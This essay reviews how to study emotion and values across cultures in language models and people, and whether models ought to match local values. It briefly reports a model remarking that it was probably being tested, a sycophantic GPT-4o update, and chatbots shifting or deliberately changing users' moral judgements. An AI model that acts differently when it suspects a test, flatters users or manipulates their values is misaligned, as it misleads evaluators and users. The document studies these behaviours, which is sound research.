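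Yousefi and Amani Rad (2026), in *Building bridges to emotion*, assembled 27 film clips for inducing emotions in Iranians. Their team rejected the happiness clips from earlier studies as unsuitable for Iran and chose four new ones, including one of Mr. Bean cheating in an exam. The other clips came from earlier research, with Persian subtitles, and produced the intended kinds of feeling in a test with 300 Iranians. This suggests that many materials can work across cultures, though the team never tested the rejected clips on participants.

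The dilemmas need similar attention. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, adapted English moral dilemmas for five other languages instead of translating them directly. A model wrote the first version, and native speakers revised it. In Korean, a dilemma about Amazon could become one about the Korean company Naver. This makes the story more natural, but people may see the two companies differently. To find out how much this matters, researchers could include both translated and adapted versions of some dilemmas.

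Next, researchers should check that each story produces the intended emotion in the model's answers. In Önen's English-only check, a story had to raise the target emotion, raise it more than other emotions, and do so consistently over repeated runs. Researchers should repeat this check in every language and for every model they test.

Without this check, researchers could mistake the effect of a weak story for a cultural difference. In the invented example, disgust raised the alignment rate by 0.25 in English and 0.05 in the other language. Suppose the stories raised the models' disgust ratings by 2 points in English but only 0.4 in the other language. The effect would then be 0.125 per point of disgust in both languages, so the stories' strength could explain the whole difference. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the increase in the rating and that a point means the same in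 each language, which requires equal loadings.

Ratings in different languages may not be directly comparable. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that models rated both excited and calm ideal feelings higher in English than in Chinese, with averages for calm of 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. The study attributes this to an "intensity bias" in English, but the ratings alone can't rule out a real cultural difference. Including several emotions in the check would help, because a bias towards strong ratings should raise all of them, while a successful disgust story should mainly raise disgust.

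A model can also recognise the purpose of the experiment. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen-3-4B was told to pretend to be a frightened person and then given a choice about saving lives. Its reasoning included the remark that the user "might be testing if the fear affects the moral judgment". A model that reasons this way may ignore the emotion or act it out more strongly. If it recognises the test more often in English, perhaps because its training data contains more psychology papers in English, this too could produce a difference between languages.

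Reading the model's reasoning would help to detect this, but the reasoning may not be in the language of the prompt. Training by Lee and colleagues raised the share of reasoning in the user's language by 62 percentage points in one model, so the share was at most 38% before. Researchers should record the language of the reasoning, since a Hindi prompt followed by English reasoning is only partly a test in Hindi.

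Steering could replace the stories, removing the need to translate them. Results from Xu and colleagues and Reichman and colleagues suggest that directions for values and emotions carry over between languages. But steering skips the step in which an event leads to an emotion, where culture may have much of its influence. Steering could still be a useful addition to the stories, because it would show whether the same internal change affects values equally in each language.

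### Answers from people

Researchers can use a model's answers to test whether an emotion's effect differs between two languages. To learn whether it should differ, they need to run the same experiment with people in each culture. They have reason to expect some differences, because Tamir and colleagues found that people tend to want emotions that fit their values, and societies rank values differently. But this link doesn't predict how much an emotion would change anyone's answers.

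Participants should answer in their own language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, confirmed that using a foreign language changes people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. They also found weaker emotions in the foreign language, but these did not explain the change in judgement. They propose instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to bring to mind. Testing everyone in English could therefore hide the norms that differ between cultures.

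The experiments also need to measure participants' emotions, ideally both before and after the dilemmas. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (Ong, O'Dhaniel and colleagues, 2014) tested how disgust affects judgments of moral dilemmas in an Asian population. In the first experiment, anger and sadness rose and happiness fell in every block of dilemmas, so the dilemmas themselves may have upset people. The researchers suspect that this hid some of the disgust the experiment induced.

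Comparing an emotion's effect between two countries takes many more participants than measuring it in one. Suppose each person sees either an emotional or a neutral story and gives one score. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in one country, researchers need about 390 people per group, or 780 in total. To detect a difference of the same size between the effects in two countries, they need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. Having each person answer several dilemmas, with and without an emotion, would reduce these numbers. Olivera-La Rosa and colleagues did this, but their 224 students may still have been too few to detect a small difference between Colombia and Spain.

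### Counting calls and dilemmas

Önen's experiment took 34,496 calls per model (616 dilemmas × 7 emotional or neutral conditions × 8 versions of the questions). Running it in eight languages with two label conditions would take 551,936 calls per model (34,496 × 8 × 2).

That total covers Spanish prompts with and without a Mexican label, but not English prompts with a Mexican label. Adding English prompts labeled with each of the seven other countries brings it to 793,408. Adding a second set of emotion stories, written locally in each of the seven languages other than English, brings it to 1,207,360, or 35 times the original. Even this may be cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, because each call returns only the number of an option.

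More calls won't make up for having too few dilemmas. Önen had 11 for each of the 56 values. Suppose an emotion's effect on the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). If the effects in two languages vary independently, the standard error of D with n dilemmas is

SE = 0.5 × √(2 / n)

With 11 dilemmas, the standard error of D is 0.21. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error, so D would have to be about 0.6, or nearly a third of the whole scale. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 98 dilemmas per value. Researchers could instead combine the items into Schwartz's ten broad values, with about 57 dilemmas each, and detect a difference of about 0.26.

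Those dilemmas must also differ from one another. Lakerveld found that the dilemmas about equality all concerned scholarships or grants, so 11 of them provide less information than 11 varied dilemmas would. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat et al., 2026) found that models' answers depended on the language for only some questions about values. A few unusual dilemmas could therefore produce most of a difference between languages. Researchers can check this by leaving out one dilemma at a time and recalculating D.

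Testing six emotions on 56 values gives 336 comparisons for each pair of cultures. At the usual 5% threshold, about 17 would be significant by chance even if culture made no difference. A better plan is to choose a few questions in advance, such as whether fear raises agreement with security equally in both cultures, and treat the other comparisons as exploratory.

### What the results would mean

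The table shows how to interpret D in people and in a model, assuming that the stories worked in every language.

| D in people | D in the model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The emotion's effect is similar in these cultures, and the model matches this |
| Near zero | Clearly different from zero | The model shows a cultural difference that people do not |
| Clearly different from zero | Near zero | The model treats the cultures alike although people differ |
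| Clearly different from zero | Same direction | The model reflects the human difference, at least roughly |
| Clearly different from zero | Opposite direction | The model gets the human difference backwards |

A difference should count as "near zero" only if the margin of error excludes any difference large enough to matter. A small study can easily miss a large difference. Even a precise estimate near zero in a model is weak evidence about people, because the model could have learned one set of emotional associations, mostly from English text, and applied it in every language.

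If D is clearly different from zero in the model, the crossed design helps explain why. A difference that appears with translated stories but not local ones probably comes from the translation or from what the event means in that culture. If it appears in Spanish whether or not the prompt mentions Mexico, it may come from the Spanish wording, which a second translation would test. If it appears in both English and Spanish whenever the prompt mentions Mexico, the model is responding to the country.

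That response could still be a stereotype. A model might make every angry Mexican character defend family honour, and the average could match the survey answers by luck. Comparing the spread of answers as well as the average would help reveal this, since real Mexicans would react to the same story differently. Researchers could also replace the country label with descriptions of individual people's values, like Lakerveld's personas, and include Mexicans who care little about tradition. If the model still gives them all the same angry reply when the prompt mentions Mexico, it is relying on nationality instead of the values described.

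## Should a model's answers match the values of the user's culture?

Even a well-designed experiment can only show whether a model's answers match those of people in some society, not whether they ought to. The ten-country audit, for instance, subtracted a national survey average from a score for the model's advice. But an adviser can disagree with most of a country without being wrong, so whether a gap is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Take three requests about arranged marriage:

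- A student asks what people in India think of it.
- A researcher asks the model to answer a survey question about it as a person from India.
- A woman of 24 in India writes that her parents have found her a husband, and asks what she should do.

The student and the researcher both need accurate answers. The student needs the real range of opinion, and the researcher needs simulated answers that vary as much as people's answers do. Survey data can show that the model has failed either of them. But accuracy isn't enough to answer the woman's question. If 70% of people in her country approve of arranged marriage, knowing this helps her understand her surroundings, but it isn't by itself a reason to marry this man.

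The same answer can therefore be right for one task and wrong for another. The tuned model that always answered that wife-beating is never justifiable was a poor substitute for surveying Kenyans, but its answer would be fine as advice to a woman whose husband beats her.

Good advice still depends on local facts. The woman needs to know the law, the consequences daughters in her position usually face for refusing, and who might help her. A model with information only about how such a refusal would go in Ohio will give her bad advice, whatever moral view its developers prefer.

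### Descriptive and normative relativism

Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies differ in their basic moral beliefs. Surveys can support or weaken it, and on sex, religion and divorce they mostly support it. Normative relativism is the claim that people ought to follow the standards of their own society, and that outsiders ought not to hold them to any other. No survey can establish that. Suppose someone argues:

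1. Most people in this society believe that a daughter should accept her parents' choice of husband.
2. Therefore, a daughter in this society should accept it.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that people should do what most of their society thinks they should. This premise is itself a moral claim, and it has the awkward consequence that every reformer is wrong until the majority agrees. As obedience in children lost favour in Great Britain, an adviser who followed national opinion would have had to give parents different advice, even if nobody had produced a new argument.

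People often adopt normative relativism because they want to be tolerant. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out a contradiction in the popular version, which holds that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and that it is therefore wrong to condemn other societies. The second claim uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to everyone, which the first claim rules out. Tolerance may well be a good principle, but its supporters need to defend it as one that holds across cultures.

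David Wong defends a more careful relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that more than one morality can be true, but that human needs and the purposes of morality rule many out. On a view like his, two societies that disagree about how much a daughter owes her parents could both be right, but a society that sells its daughters could still be wrong.

### Adapting to local values

The best argument for adapting to local values is that the companies training the models have no authority to choose values for everyone else. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the models that people everywhere use for advice, and nobody in Nigeria or India elected them. The American Anthropological Association raised a similar worry in 1947, when it warned that the declaration of human rights the United Nations was preparing might state only the values prevalent in Western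 Europe and America.

There is also a practical argument for adapting, since customs often contain knowledge that an outsider lacks. Where pensions are rare and a couple will live with relatives, the family's opinion of a husband matters in ways that a foreign adviser might miss. A model that adapts would treat the woman's situation as ordinary. It might suggest questions for the man and his family, or ways to ask for more time, and it wouldn't start by treating her parents as a problem.

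The difficulty is that "local values" usually means a national average, and most variation in values lies within countries. The people who ask for advice may also be unusual. Suppose 80% of young women in a country accept arranged marriage and 20% object to it, and that 5% of those who accept it and 40% of those who object would ask a chatbot what to do (all invented figures). The share of objectors among those who ask is then

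(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 67%

A model that assumed everyone held the majority view would misjudge two out of three of these users. It would also misjudge members of religious minorities and the children of migrants, who may follow their parents' customs at home and different ones at work.

A country label makes this worse if the model treats it as a description of the person. The woman may have mentioned India only so that the model would get the law right. Models have attributed a Chinese persona's shame to Confucian values when the event was a quarrel about a house. Advice based on a similar guess would tell her what an Indian daughter is supposed to feel.

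Deferring to a culture can also mean deferring to whoever has power in it. Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), argued that many customs that groups want to protect concern marriage and the home, where they affect women most, while older men often speak for the group. Surveys include young women's views, but a model matched to survey results would still give a young woman answers heavily influenced by her parents' generation.

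### A common core

Others want a small set of values to hold everywhere. For marriage, an obvious candidate is Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses. This requirement separates an arranged marriage that the woman can refuse from a forced one, a distinction that a national average doesn't show. A model that followed Article 16 would ask whether she is free to refuse. If her family had threatened her, the model would help her find safety wherever she lived.

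The main argument for this is that it protects the dissenter. Supporters can also point to agreement between societies, since people in most countries put benevolence near the top of Schwartz's ten values and power near the bottom. But widely shared values can still be wrong, as when most societies accepted slavery. The argument for relativism has a similar gap, because it infers from disagreement that nobody is right. The case for consent therefore has to rest on what happens to people who are forced to marry.

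The core may also not have been fully universal in 1948. No state voted against the Declaration, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which had objected to the article on marriage. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

The larger problem is that the core leaves many questions unanswered. Suppose the woman is free to refuse, likes the man well enough, and wants to know how much her parents' wishes should count. Article 16 doesn't cover that. Consent can also be hard to judge. If refusing means that her parents will never speak to her again, people would disagree about whether she is free to refuse.

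### Presenting several views, or following the user

Pluralists would leave much of the answer to the user. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do: present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as some population. Matching a population suits the researcher's survey, but it would be strange for the woman who wants advice, because her answer would be picked at random, with more common views more likely to come up.

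A model that presents several views could explain why some people regard marriage as a bond between families and others think the couple alone should decide. It could then ask the user which considerations matter to her. This respects her without guessing her values from her country. She may well care about both her parents' wishes and her own freedom.

Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. If the bride were 14, a balanced list of opinions about whether she should marry would be the wrong answer, so pluralism needs limits, set by something like the common core. Following the user's values also has limits. The user might be the father, asking how to make his daughter agree, and serving his values would then work against a person who isn't in the conversation.

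Critics also reply that a supposedly neutral default reflects a particular culture. Asking "What do *you* want?" implies that the decision belongs to one person, which families may dispute. Starting with "What would this mean for your family?" would give more weight to the family instead. No order of questions is neutral, but a default that users can notice and change does less harm than one they can't.

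For the woman in the example, the most defensible answer seems to combine a firm rule about consent with attention to what she says she values. The model would use her country to describe the law and the likely consequences, but not to guess her beliefs. This is a moral judgement, and someone who thinks families have independent authority over marriage will reject part of it.

### An experiment on users' values

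*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a neutral-sounding conversation can influence the user's values, in a September 2026 experiment with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant gave written advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each one. All the dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.

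Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants discussed the case with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each. They sent at least five messages unless they reached a ten-minute limit first. The researchers had told each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

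The main outcome was personal focus, calculated as

(4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

OC, SE, CO and ST are a person's average ratings for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, after subtracting that person's average for the whole questionnaire. Each weight is the number of questions used for that average. A positive score means the person considers personal values more important than social ones.

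All four groups began slightly on the social side of a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. After the conversations, personal focus had risen more with all three models than in the control group, by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with GPT-5.4, 0.38 (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37) with Gemini. By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, these differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant.

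If a tenth of the variance in a value lies between countries, a country one between-country standard deviation above the world average is about 0.32 total standard deviations above it. The conversations moved people slightly more than that, but the effect lasted only a few minutes, whereas national differences last for decades.

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. People's uncorrected ratings of self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, changed little. Self-transcendence fell in relative terms because their average rating across the whole questionnaire rose.

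Rahman and colleagues connect the direction of the shift with the Western lean that other researchers have found in models' answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The people who chatted spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, and they wrote about it as they went. Unlike the fixed text, the models could also raise new considerations. Extra reflection on a stranger's career might make achievement more prominent whoever the partner was. Conversations with a person, or with a model instructed to start from the family's point of view, would help separate these explanations.

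#### Moving together without becoming alike

One worry is that widespread use of chatbots will make people's values or writing more alike (homogenisation). The participants moved in the same direction, but the researchers detected no convergence in how they ranked the four groups of values. The participants' advice didn't become more similar either, although they reused words and ideas from their own conversations. Variation did shrink in how sharply people separated important values from unimportant ones. By the third dilemma, people who had chatted differed less from one another in this respect than the control group did, partly because variation had risen among the controls.

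Chatbots could shift several cultures in the same direction without reducing the differences between them. Suppose the average personal focus is −0.4 in one country and −0.8 in another (invented figures). If chatbots raise both averages by 0.4, the gap stays the same. It narrows only if the second country's average rises more than the first's. All 200 participants lived in the United States, so the experiment can't show which would happen.

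Writing offers more direct evidence of convergence. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha in which AI suggestions made non-Western users' writing more Western in style. They also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements, and the change lasted two weeks. The thinking partners' effect was much briefer, but people who consult a chatbot every day might feel it at each decision. Nobody has yet tested whether such shifts accumulate.

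### What developers say they want

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That is harder to apply when a woman's parents and friends live by different norms. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This seems to be a reason not to adopt a particular view of marriage just because a user mentioned India.

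OpenAI's policy on localisation, or adapting its products to particular countries, is more explicit. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) includes "reflecting cultural norms and values" in its description of a locally relevant system. But it promises that localisation in ChatGPT, which may change language or tone, "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Much of the advice about a marriage isn't factual, so this promise covers only part of it.

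The October 2025 version of the Model Spec sets a broader limit. In it, OpenAI (2025) called human rights paramount and barred localisation from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the weakest defaults, which context alone can override. The limit on localisation applies to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, while outside developers who build on its models are encouraged, but not required, to follow it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found these "red-line" principles unchanged in the new one.

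Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage on paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked, but not to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The model could therefore ask the woman how she would feel about the marriage in ten years, but it shouldn't assume she secretly hopes to escape it.

OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviour will suit everyone, and has gathered views on its defaults from more than 1,000 people worldwide. It reported that their preferences matched the existing text in many cases. If these people were spread evenly, there would be about five per country, too few to represent the disagreements within any country.

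Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts it with OpenAI's rules because it puts more emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a presence that people of many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. It says this means helping people on their own terms and being wary of flattening the world's diversity, but doesn't require Claude to please everyone or avoid taking a stance. This is closest to the pluralist position. OpenAI's policies combine a common core of human rights with some local adaptation and considerable deference to the individual user.

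Models don't always follow published policies. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own specifications, found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily, although OpenAI's specification prohibited this. A model with that fault might agree with both the daughter who refuses and the father who insists.
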